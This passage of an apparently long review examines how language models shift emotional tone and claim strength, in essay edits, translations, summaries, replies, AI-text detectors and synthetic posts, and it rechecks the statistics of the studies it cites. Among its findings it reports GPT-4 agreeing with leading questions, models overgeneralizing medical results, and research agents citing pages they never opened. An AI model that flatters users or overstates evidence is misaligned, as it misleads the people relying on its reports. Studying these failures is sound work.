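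The paper's German results have a similar problem. The classifier gave each short argument probabilities of being positive, negative and neutral, which must add up to 1, yet the reported average changes are +162%, +107% and +147%. The three probabilities can't all rise in the same text, but their average percentage changes can all be positive, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 counts as +900%, while a fall can't exceed 100%. The paper's statement that the German texts became strongly more positive therefore needs better support than these averages.

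Huber and Niklaus also sorted the English rewrites by direction, counting any change beyond 20% either way as a shift. They report 335 negative shifts (46.16%), 203 neutral cases (26.40%) and 211 positive shifts (27.44%). The percentages don't match the counts, which add up to 749, the number of English texts, and yield 44.7%, 27.1% and 28.2%. Changing 335 to 355 produces all three printed percentages, so a single wrong digit is the likely cause.

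The error doesn't alter the ranking. Negative shifts were the most common outcome, but they occurred in fewer than half of the rewrites. Many of the shifts may also be too small to notice, since a 20% change for an essay that starts at 0.13 is less than 0.03 points.

Both studies can be right, because polarity is an average valence, and a strongly emotional text can have an average near zero. Suppose a text has 20 positive words, each scored +0.4, and 10 negative words, each scored −0.4. Its polarity is the average of the 30 scores, 0.133. A rewrite with 27 positive and 15 negative words has a polarity of 0.114. Those are almost exactly the averages in *CLEAR*, yet the rewrite has 40% more emotional words. The number of negative words grows faster than the number of positive ones in this example, which isn't the pattern in the general edits by the other three models, so the example shows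 only that a slight drop in polarity doesn't rule out a large rise in emotional wording.

Llama 3.1 may also have edited with more restraint. Its rewrites of the first drafts scored only 3.6% higher on subjectivity. The prompt could be responsible, because it included examples of sentences that people had revised, which the model could imitate. Abdulhai and colleagues instead supplied an expert's comments on what to fix, without examples of how a person would word the changes. Running one model on the same drafts with both prompts would show how much the examples matter.

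### Translating a novel

A translator has less freedom than an editor because the content of every sentence is fixed in advance. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, studied 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had translated into Italian. Professional literary translators then corrected these translations (post-editing). The baseline was a published human translation.

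The word counts are based on an Italian emotion lexicon, which also rates how strongly each word is associated with emotion. The researchers used these ratings to find the 20 most emotionally intense sentences in the human translation, then checked how many of them were about as intense in the other versions.

| Italian version | Emotion words | All words | Share | Peaks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
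| Human translation | 738 | 2,218 | 33.3% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | 718 | 2,175 | 33.0% | 5 |
| GPT-3.5, post-edited | 745 | 2,279 | 32.7% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 717 | 2,190 | 32.7% | 6 |
| GPT-4, post-edited | 728 | 2,232 | 32.6% | 7 |
| Mistral | 636 | 2,026 | 31.4% | 6 |
| Mistral, post-edited | 731 | 2,253 | 32.4% | 4 |

All three models used fewer emotion words than the human translator, the opposite of the result for the student essays. But emotion words make up a very similar share of each translation, and Mistral's count is low largely because its translation is shorter. The lexicon is also very broad, since it marks a third of a novel's words as emotional.

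The peaks differ more. Post-editing recovered three peaks for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4, but left the Mistral version with two fewer. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators who had to repair Mistral's basic errors had less attention left for style. That is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of two sentences. The paper's percentages are also wrong for a total of 20 peaks. It gives 38% for 5 peaks and 46% for 6, which would fit a total of 13. The correct figures are 25% and 30%, and even the best post-edited version kept only 40% of the peaks.

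Some of that loss would occur with any translator. The researchers chose these sentences because the human version scored unusually high on them, and part of any extreme score comes from chance word choices. A second human translation would probably score lower on them too. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the loss the models caused.

Castaldo and colleagues also ran a much larger test in the other direction, translating about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of amateur science fiction from Italian into English. These translations contained more emotion words than the originals. TowerPlus, a small language model built for translation, generally amplified emotion more than NLLB, a conventional translation system, and used significantly more words associated with trust, surprise and anticipation.

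The switch from too few emotion words to too many may have more to do with the measurements than with the models. The novel was compared with another translation, while the amateur stories were compared with their source text. The larger test also used the NRC lexicon, which was built for English and later adapted to other languages. If the Italian version covers fewer emotional words, any translation into English will appear to add emotion. Castaldo and colleagues also tried two other measures and found that the direction of the shift depended on the measure. The gap between TowerPlus and NLLB is more reliable evidence because both systems translated the same stories into the same language.

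## Summaries of reviews, interviews and medical papers

A summary should match its source in tone and in the strength of its claims, because the person who asks for one wants the same content in fewer words. The source is therefore the obvious baseline for judging a model's habits. Summaries test those habits more cleanly than essay revisions do, since somebody who asks for a revision might welcome livelier prose.

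In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. A summary counted as changing the framing if its label differed from its source's. "Framing" here means overall sentiment, which is narrower than the interpretive lens that Pastorino and Moosavi looked for in BBC summaries.

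On average, the sentiment changed in 26.42% of summaries, but the models varied a lot:

| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. In replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues reported that GPT-4o-mini's sentiment labels for 500 reviews matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, and a model never changed the sentiment, exactly one of the two labels (for the review and its summary) would still be wrong in 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7% of cases, which is about the rate of change for the two Llama models on reviews. The real error rate is probably lower, because a classifier that mislabels a review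 will often mislabel its summary in the same way, and because star ratings don't always match what customers write. But the check didn't cover summaries or interviews, so it's unclear how many of the changes are errors.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives an example of the problem. A customer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and looks but complained about its storage and battery, and was sending it back. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary mentions the praise, then the faults, then the return, and it's hard to see what it got wrong. Many people would call the original review negative too.

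### Mostly towards neutral

The earlier version also gives the direction of the changes for the first four models in the table. These are averages across the four, as shares of all summaries:

| Change | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.6% | 7.9% |
| Negative to positive | 1.8% | 0.3% |
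| Positive to negative | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In summaries of reviews, the most common change for all four models was from positive to neutral, which dampens the sentiment. Overall, 14.7% of the review summaries lost a clear sentiment and only 2.7% gained one. The interview summaries were closer to balanced, with 13.0% losing a clear sentiment and 10.4% gaining one.

These shares depend on how many texts started out in each category. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 reviews were positive and 100 were neutral. Then the 104 that went from positive to neutral would be 15% of the positive reviews, while the 21 that went from neutral to positive would be 21% of the neutral ones. So a neutral review could be more likely to gain a tone than a positive review was to lose one, even though a shopper who read all the summaries would mostly notice the loss of tone.

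One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that people also make choices about emphasis and tone. Alessa and colleagues replied that human summarisers aren't feasible at this scale, so the relevant question is whether the models' bias is acceptable. That's a fair answer for a shop deciding whether to use a model, but it leaves open whether the flattening is specific to models or happens whenever anyone shortens a review.

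### Would you buy this headset?

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test of whether a changed tone affects decisions. Researchers asked 70 people to read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

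However, the researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes, in which a neutral or negative review had become positive. Such changes occurred in only about 4% of the four models' review summaries. The experiment is good evidence that a wrongly positive summary can help sell a product, but it didn't test the most common change, from positive to neutral, which would presumably reduce sales.

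The paper's abstract nevertheless says that people "are 32% more likely to purchase" a product after reading a model's summary of a review. The 32 is a difference in percentage points (84 − 52). The relative increase is 62% (84 / 52 = 1.62). The abstract also leaves out how the researchers chose the summaries, which turns a result about a few extreme cases into a present-tense claim about summaries in general.

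### From one trial to everybody

Models often do the same thing to other people's research. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Another 600 covered 100 full medical articles that also had expert-written summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

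Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalized if it applied a result to a whole category without specifying how many members it covered, stated the result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

In an invented example, a medical paper includes the sentence "over eight weeks, the 42 adults with insomnia who took evening walks fell asleep 11 minutes sooner, on average, than the 42 who did not." A model summarises this as "Evening walks help people with insomnia fall asleep faster." The summary extends a result about 42 walkers to people with insomnia in general, and changes the past tense "fell" to the present tense "help". It also omits the eight weeks and the 11 minutes, so a reader can't tell how small the benefit was or whether it lasted. The model may also turn the result into advice by adding that people with insomnia should take evening walks.

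In one summary, Llama 3.3 called the drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index.

The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in the articles themselves, and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. These figures pool several versions of GPT-4 with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but the results differed greatly between models. Compared with the experts' summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek.

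### Odds and chances

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance is p₁ in one group and p₀ in another, then

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

In the study, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, which gives odds of 20 / 80 = 0.25. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, which gives odds of 65 / 35 = 1.86. The odds ratio is 1.86 / 0.25, or about 7.4, but a summary was only 3.25 times (65 / 20) as likely as an abstract to contain a generalized conclusion.

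An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes common. Something that already happens 20% of the time can't become more than five times as likely, because five times 20% is 100%. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's tendency to generalize as 39 times that of the medical abstracts, but the model generalized in 89 of its 100 summaries, about 4.5 times as often as the abstracts did.

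Their abstract likewise describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely". The shopping experiment happens to have the same odds ratio, but there the people who read summaries were only 1.6 times as likely to buy. If a fifth of the expert summaries had contained generalized conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that the models' summaries were about 2.7 times as likely to contain one, which is still a large difference.

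Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of the three Claude versions differed significantly from the abstracts. The recommendation is convincing for Claude 2, which generalized in 19 of 100 medical summaries, but much less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalized in 40. They count ChatGPT-4.5, which generalized in 41, among the models that overgeneralize. A difference of one summary in 100 isn't meaningful, even if it puts the two models on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

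Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the overall odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. The number of summaries with such conclusions rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Is it sensationalism?

The sentence "Evening walks help people with insomnia fall asleep faster" is probably not sensational by Khawar and Boukes's definition, because it has no hyperbole, exclamation mark or curiosity gap. An emotion lexicon would score it about the same as the trial's own sentence. But it makes the finding sound bigger, as an exaggerated headline would.

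It therefore makes sense to treat the strength of a claim separately from its emotional tone. A model could tone down a customer's enthusiasm and overstate a scientist's conclusion, and a tool that checked only for emotional wording would miss the overstatement.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, questions whether these summaries overstate anything, arguing that the study measures departures from an abstract's wording but not whether the broader claim is justified. Abstracts are unusually cautious, and scientists routinely go further in the discussion sections of their own papers. Some of the study's examples support this objection. According to one original, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The study counts this as an overgeneralization,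 but the change of tense would mislead few readers.

The dulaglutide summary is harder to excuse because a doctor might act on the word "safe". The comparison with *Journal Watch* also weakens the objection, since its pieces are summaries too and mostly kept to the scope of the original articles. However, they are written by experts for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a university press office might exaggerate more.

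### Newer models

Grawitch informally tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a single article, the study itself. The overgeneralizations did not reliably appear. The larger studies from 2026 suggest that overstatement persists, but they test different tasks, so they can't show whether the odds ratios have changed.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human summaries of texts, including science news, with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The raters found the human summaries more faithful but GPT's and Claude's more coherent. Faithfulness covers every kind of error, so this is only indirect evidence about the scope of claims.

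In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined research reports that models had compiled from many documents. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially overstated. Depending on the set of questions, 23–32% of conclusions scored 3 or more for two versions of GPT-5.6, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring problem was that reports stated a result from a particular setting without its limits.

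The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of a sample of the conclusions the judge had flagged. Part of the overstatement came from models citing pages they hadn't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. But when the researchers supplied the full documents, which is closer to an ordinary summary, GPT-5.6 Luna still overstated 23% of its conclusions and Claude Sonnet 5 overstated 51%. Instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence cut these rates to 12% and 25%, so asking for care doesn't always backfire.

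One possible cause is that models accept general claims more readily than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models consistently rated such claims higher than laypeople did. A model may therefore write "evening walks help people with insomnia" and leave out that the study followed 42 adults for eight weeks.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models also overstated what related papers had established, then recognised most of these overstatements when asked to check each paper separately. Much of the tendency to present new research as already studied therefore seems to arise in the writing. Better models may not fix this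 by themselves, since across 22 models the more capable ones judged more accurately but departed further from their judgments when they wrote.

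## Replies to emotional posts and prompts

A summary should keep the tone of its source, but a reply doesn't have to. People answer angry posts with anger, jokes, sympathy or dry corrections. A chat model might write in the same register whatever it receives, or it might match the emotion of its input. In an online argument, calm replies could help settle the dispute, while replies that match the mood could escalate it.

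### Climate posts from Reddit and Twitter

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested this with 10,900 Reddit texts and 12,200 tweets about climate change. They used Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024. In the reply task, they gave a model a post with no instructions. In the continuation task, they told it to assume it was the author and expand the passage. A classifier then labelled each original and model-written text as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions.

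The most detailed figures are for Gemma's continuations of Reddit posts:

| Label of the original post | Continuations with the same label |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% |
| Fear | 38% |
| Anger | 34% |
| Disgust | 22% |
| Sadness | 13% |
| Joy | 10% |
| Surprise | 1% |

About two-thirds of the angry posts and seven in eight of the sad ones got replies with a different emotion label, often neutral. Gemma's replies were even more often neutral, including those to more than half of the posts in every emotional category. Llama 3 kept the original emotion more consistently, while Llama 3.3 and Claude leaned further towards neutral. Some of the models' joyful texts were written in response to negative originals.

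However, Gemma's continuations added an emotion to 60% of the neutral posts. A significant share of continuations were also angry when the original post wasn't. Even among the replies, 21% of those to disgusted posts and 14% of those to surprised posts were angry.

This may explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Its main finding is that the models weakened negative emotions, but according to its discussion, anger and fear increased in most cases. For anger, both could be true. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are angry and 34% of them get angry continuations, which makes 102. If 30% of the other 700 also get angry continuations, that adds 210, and the total rises to 312 even though most of the angry posts lost their anger. In this example, the model would hardly be following its input, since angry posts would get angry continuations only slightly more often than other posts. The 34% therefore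 doesn't show that Gemma picks up anger unless it is compared with how often Gemma continues other posts angrily.

Xu and colleagues also report that emotional intensity fell. They measured intensity by the classifier's probability for each emotion, but that probability is closer to a measure of confidence. "I'm a bit annoyed" is clearly angry and might score near 1, while a furious but sarcastic post might score much lower. In its comparison with human text, the paper also prints the same seven rows of results for Reddit and Twitter but assigns them to different emotions. At least one platform's results must be wrong, so the fall in intensity is less certain than the changes of label.

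The study compares the models' replies with the posts they answer, not with human replies to those posts. People also answer angry posts calmly, so a calmer reply isn't necessarily a biased one. Nobody told the models they were on Reddit, so they may have answered as assistants, and most people would expect a measured explanation from an assistant.

The continuation task is a better test because a person who starts a rant usually continues it, though some people calm down by the second paragraph. Researchers could check this by cutting real posts in half, having a model continue the first half, and comparing its continuation with the author's.

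### Leading questions put to GPT-4

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, makes the stronger claim that GPT-4 compensates for a user's negativity by becoming more positive. The test used 52 questions, each worded in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, for a total of 156 prompts. One neutral prompt was "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version said it was obvious that coffee does, the negative version said it was dubious, and both asked the model to agree. GPT-4 answered each prompt once and rated its own answer as positive, negative or neutral.

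According to the table in Bardol's paper, negatively worded prompts got negative answers 11.5% of the time, no more often than neutral prompts did. They got positive answers 34.6% of the time, compared with 15.4% for neutral prompts. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that GPT-4 switches into a "comfort mode" when it detects frustration.

The paper's other figures don't fit that table. Its text says that 14 of the 52 answers to negative wording were negative, which is 27%. It also gives totals for all 156 answers: 44 positive, 91 neutral and 21 negative. Those totals add up only with the figure of 14:

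| Wording of the question | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Neutral | 8 | 38 | 6 |
| Negative, from the table | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Negative, from the text and totals | 10 | 28 | 14 |

The text also mentions 10 negative answers to neutral wording, which fits neither version. The abstract reports that about 14% of the answers to negative prompts were negative, 58% neutral and 28% positive, but those are the shares for all 156 prompts.

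If the totals are right, negative wording drew more than twice as many negative answers as neutral wording, and the rebound largely disappears. But the evidence for an effect in this direction is only borderline, because 14 against 6 is a small difference when each question has one answer per wording.

The ratings also measured stance rather than emotion, because GPT-4 had to label its answer as taking an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. An answer can deny that coffee helps and still be cheerful in tone. The labels are also ambiguous for the sceptical wording, because an answer that agrees with the user's doubt affirms what the user said but denies the claim about coffee.

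Positive wording had the clearest effect. When the user called a claim obvious, GPT-4's answer was positive in 26 cases and negative in 1, compared with 8 positive and 6 negative when the user asked neutrally. This looks more like sycophancy than a response to the user's mood.

Bardol also concludes that wording made almost no difference on sensitive topics such as gun control. The example answers support this, but the paper's breakdown for those topics shows negative answers to 67% of negatively worded prompts, 8% of neutral ones and none of the positive ones. If those figures are right, wording mattered even more on sensitive topics.

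### Expression leakage

The mood of a prompt can also affect an answer even when that mood is irrelevant to the request. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. They gave models the start of a sentence to complete, such as "Her passion is", alone or after an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence was positive (a stranger's compliment), neutral (a walk down a hallway) or negative (lost keys).

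In one example, a small Llama model completed "The painting reveals" with a hidden world of ancient civilisations and mystical creatures. When the prompt began with a woman receiving an angry phone call, the model completed it with a dark secret about her husband's past.

A classifier estimated how likely each completion was to be positive, neutral or negative. For a positive or negative added sentence, the researchers counted a leak whenever

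P(added sentiment | completion with the added sentence) > P(added sentiment | completion without it)

The leakage rate is the share of comparisons that meet this condition. If the added sentence had no effect, the rate would be about 0.5. Across 12 Llama and Qwen models and two sets of prompts, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. Negative sentences generally leaked more than positive ones, and larger models mostly leaked less than smaller ones from the same family. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no consistent difference.

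These rates measure the direction of the shifts but not their size. A rise in the probability of a negative tone from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.90. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a leakage rate of 0.70 means that the average shift is about half their standard deviation, so many completions would still move the other way.

People might do the same thing, but the study has no human completions for comparison. Readers normally assume that neighbouring sentences belong to one story, so someone asked to complete "I missed the morning bus again. The music sounded" might well write "awful". That wouldn't be a failure to ignore irrelevant information, and some of the leakage is probably ordinary storytelling. A better test of irrelevance would mention the missed bus before asking for a tax deadline.

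### How a model can soften a mood and still follow it

At first sight, leakage seems to conflict with the climate study, in which models toned emotions down. But the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose tone runs from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), and a model's output follows a simple rule:

tone of output = a + b × tone of input

Here a is the model's tone when the input is neutral, and b is how strongly its tone follows the input's. If b is 0, the tone is fixed. If b is 1 and a is 0, the model matches the input's tone.

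If a model has a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, its reply to a neutral post has a tone of 0.10. Its reply to an angry post with a tone of −0.6 has a tone of −0.08, which a classifier would probably call neutral.

Xu and colleagues would compare the reply (−0.08) with the post (−0.6) and find that the model had removed most of the anger. Köprü and colleagues would compare the same reply with the reply to neutral input (0.10) and find that some of the anger had carried over into the reply. A model can therefore soften every angry message it receives and still answer angry people less cheerfully than others.

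*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found signs of both tendencies in the same models. ChatGPT and two early open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, were given 800 tweets about 20 events, rated how willing they were to share each one, and wrote a reply. The tweets expressed seven emotions, with neutral tweets as a control. Both the ratings and the replies leaned positive, but the replies also picked up the emotion of the tweet, an effect called emotional contagion.

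How closely a model follows the mood of a prompt (b) probably depends on the task. In the climate study, anger and fear scores were generally higher in continuations than in replies. It makes sense for a model to follow a mood more closely when it writes as the angry person than when it answers that person. The leakage study also used continuations, and its models were much smaller than Gemma and the two Llama models in the climate study, so its results may overstate how closely a large model's replies follow the user's mood.

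### Detecting model text by its steady tone

Some researchers have tried to identify model prose by its evenness. *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SentiDetect, a detector based on the assumption that a model's text keeps its pattern of sentiment when another model rewrites it neutrally, while a person's text changes more. *DSIPA* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further.

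The detector first has a model rewrite the text several times under instructions such as "Rewrite this more straightforwardly." It then estimates how likely the original and each rewrite are to be negative, neutral and positive. The difference between them is

D = (1/I) × Σᵢ Σₖ |ln pₖ(original) − ln pₖ(rewrite i)|

where I is the number of rewrites and k runs over the three sentiments. If D is below a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the text as model-written.

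The *DSIPA* paper prints scores for a few short sentences, which are enough for a worked case with one rewrite:

| Sentence | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Service was terribly slow" | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| "It felt a bit underwhelming" | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| "The food was somewhat bland" | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

Suppose a customer writes "Service was terribly slow", and the neutral rewrite gets the same scores as "It felt a bit underwhelming". Then

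D = ln(0.72 / 0.18) + ln(0.70 / 0.22) + ln(0.12 / 0.06) = 3.24

Now suppose a model writes "It felt a bit underwhelming", and the rewrite gets the same scores as "The food was somewhat bland". D is then 0.49. With a threshold of 1, the detector would get both right.

But the model's sentence scored low because it contained little emotion to remove. A reserved customer could have written the same sentence, and the detector would have classified it as machine-written. In this example the amount of emotion determines the result, although Li and colleagues say their method doesn't rely on how much emotion a text expresses.

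The results for different kinds of text also suggest that the detectors pick up more than emotion. SentiDetect's scores below are for its simpler version. RAIDAR is an older detector that looks at how a text changes when a model rewrites it, without focusing on sentiment. All scores are F1, in percent:

| Type of text | SentiDetect, GPT-4 text | RAIDAR, GPT-4 text | SentiDetect, Llama 3.3 text | RAIDAR, Llama 3.3 text |
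|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 59.0 | 54.5 | 70.2 | 61.4 |
| Programming code | 78.3 | 55.2 | 95.7 | 81.1 |
| Student essays | 58.8 | 53.2 | 72.4 | 62.6 |
| Paper abstracts | 82.8 | 75.3 | 89.2 | 79.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 77.0 | 68.7 | 85.6 | 75.1 |

On Llama 3.3's text, SentiDetect did best on programming code, which expresses hardly any emotion. The sentiment scores may reflect something else there, such as the wording of comments. SentiDetect's detection scores on GPT-4's news and essays are poor. For comparison, a detector that called every text model-written would score 67 if half of the texts were.

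Familiar wording could also explain the stability. Text written by one model may already use phrases common in model writing, so another model changes few words when rewriting it, and the sentiment stays much the same. RAIDAR uses this tendency to detect model text, but SentiDetect outperformed it on every kind of text, so the sentiment scores seem to add useful information. GPT-4 did the rewriting, yet its own text was harder to detect than Llama's, which counts against the idea that it merely recognised its own style. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing human and model texts in which the rewrite changed the same number of words.

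Another measurement in *DSIPA* avoids the problem because it involves no rewriting. Li and colleagues scored the sentiment of every sentence in 100 human texts and 100 model texts of each type, and averaged the change from one sentence to the next:

shift rate = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ |sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ|

Here n is the number of sentences and sᵢ is the sentiment of sentence i. The average was about 0.31 for human texts and 0.15 for model texts, so the models' tone changed about half as much between neighbouring sentences.

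A model text could be much too cheerful throughout and still count as stable, because five sentences that all score 0.8 have the same shift rate, 0, as five neutral sentences that all score 0. The halved shift rate could also come from weaker emotion, since halving every sentence's score halves the changes between sentences.

Detection is harder for short texts, which is a drawback on social media. *DSIPA*'s F1 score on news written by GPT-5.2 rose from 78.5 with 64 tokens to 92.1 with 1,024.

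### Synthetic posts

Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, compared model-written posts with real posts about the 2022 US midterm elections and real posts by Dutch influencers. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash real posts as examples and asked for similar ones. Some prompts used examples from one platform, while others mixed examples on the same topic from several platforms.

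With the mixed prompts, GPT-4o used far more emojis than the real posts did. It averaged 0.96 per election post (0.13 in the real posts) and 6.85 per influencer post (2.03 in the real posts). Claude used somewhat more than the real posts (0.23 and 2.83), and Gemini used fewer (0.05 and 1.76). The excess is therefore mostly specific to GPT-4o.

A classifier also labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentages of election posts that were negative or neutral; the rest were positive.

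| Examples in the prompt | Label | Real posts | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Negative | 31.6 | 16.6 | 20.3 | 25.0 |
| Facebook | Neutral | 44.5 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 35.6 |
| Twitter | Negative | 38.3 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| Twitter | Neutral | 35.4 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 28.2 |
| Reddit | Negative | 73.3 | 65.6 | 73.4 | 69.2 |
| Reddit | Neutral | 20.8 | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
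| Mixed | Negative | 48.6 | 42.4 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Mixed | Neutral | 34.2 | 20.2 | 17.4 | 16.4 |

GPT-4o wrote too few negative posts in every case. For tweets, 23.3% of its posts were negative, compared with 38.3% of real ones, an amplification ratio of 0.61. Claude and Gemini usually wrote too few as well, but with the mixed prompts both wrote more than the real share, at a ratio of 1.14.

The study's two datasets allow 24 comparisons between a model's posts and real ones. In all 24, the model wrote fewer neutral posts and more positive ones. The models' posts were also usually less negative than real posts.

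This is the opposite of the shift towards neutral in the climate study. The most likely reason is the task. A model usually replies to a post as itself, but here it was playing a social media user, and it may treat opinionated or excited posts as typical of that role. Real feeds also contain many dull posts, such as links to polling information, and a model asked for realistic posts may leave these out.

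The influencer figures are weaker evidence than the election figures. A real YouTube description in the sample contained about 11 links, while the models' versions contained two or three. Links are neutral, so text with fewer of them looks more emotional even if the rest is the same. Also, some influencers wrote in Dutch. The paper names a multilingual classifier but links to an English one, which might label Dutch posts neutral because it can't process Dutch.

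### Anger in simulated publics

*Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared simulated personas' responses to news events with Facebook users' reactions to links about the same events. Each of the 537 American and Canadian personas had an age, education, personality, political leaning and set of moral values. The events included the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights. The personas reproduced several of the differences between groups of people, but they expressed less anger than the real users.

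Part of that gap may come from comparing the personas with people who chose to react on Facebook. An angry reaction takes one click, and people who are angry about a story are probably more likely to react than people who don't care. The personas were instead matched to the two countries' populations in age, sex and education. The researchers also set some of the links between personality and emotion by hand, such as the link between neuroticism and anger. If they set these too low, the personas would seem too calm regardless of the language model's own tendencies.

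Both this study and the one on synthetic posts are weak evidence about outrage in posts that models write as partisans. Tari and colleagues measured negativity, which includes sadness and worry as well as outrage, and their prompts asked for posts like the examples, not for posts by a committed Republican or Democrat. Marigliano and colleagues measured anger, but they compared it with reaction buttons, not with what partisans write. Qiang (2025), in *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, also says that extreme emotions are often weaker in model-written posts than in real ones, but this claim comes from a review of earlier work.

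A partisan persona could easily have the opposite effect. Suppose real strong partisans express outrage in 20% of their posts, but a model expresses it in 60% because it treats "strong partisan" as a request for outrage. The amplification ratio is then 3, even though each post might look realistic by itself. To measure the ratio, researchers would need real posts by people with the same politics about the same events, and a prompt that named the writer's politics without mentioning anger.

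## ChatGPT's unrequested reassurance

The angry posts in the climate study at least showed how their writers felt. Many questions to ChatGPT show nothing of the kind, and in the winter of 2025–26 users complained that it comforted them anyway. Its maker, OpenAI, came to agree. When it replaced ChatGPT's most-used model in March 2026, OpenAI admitted in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the old one could feel "cringe" and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". (OpenAI's "Instant" models answer quickly, while its "Thinking" models reason at more length first.)

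### Warmer, then more measured

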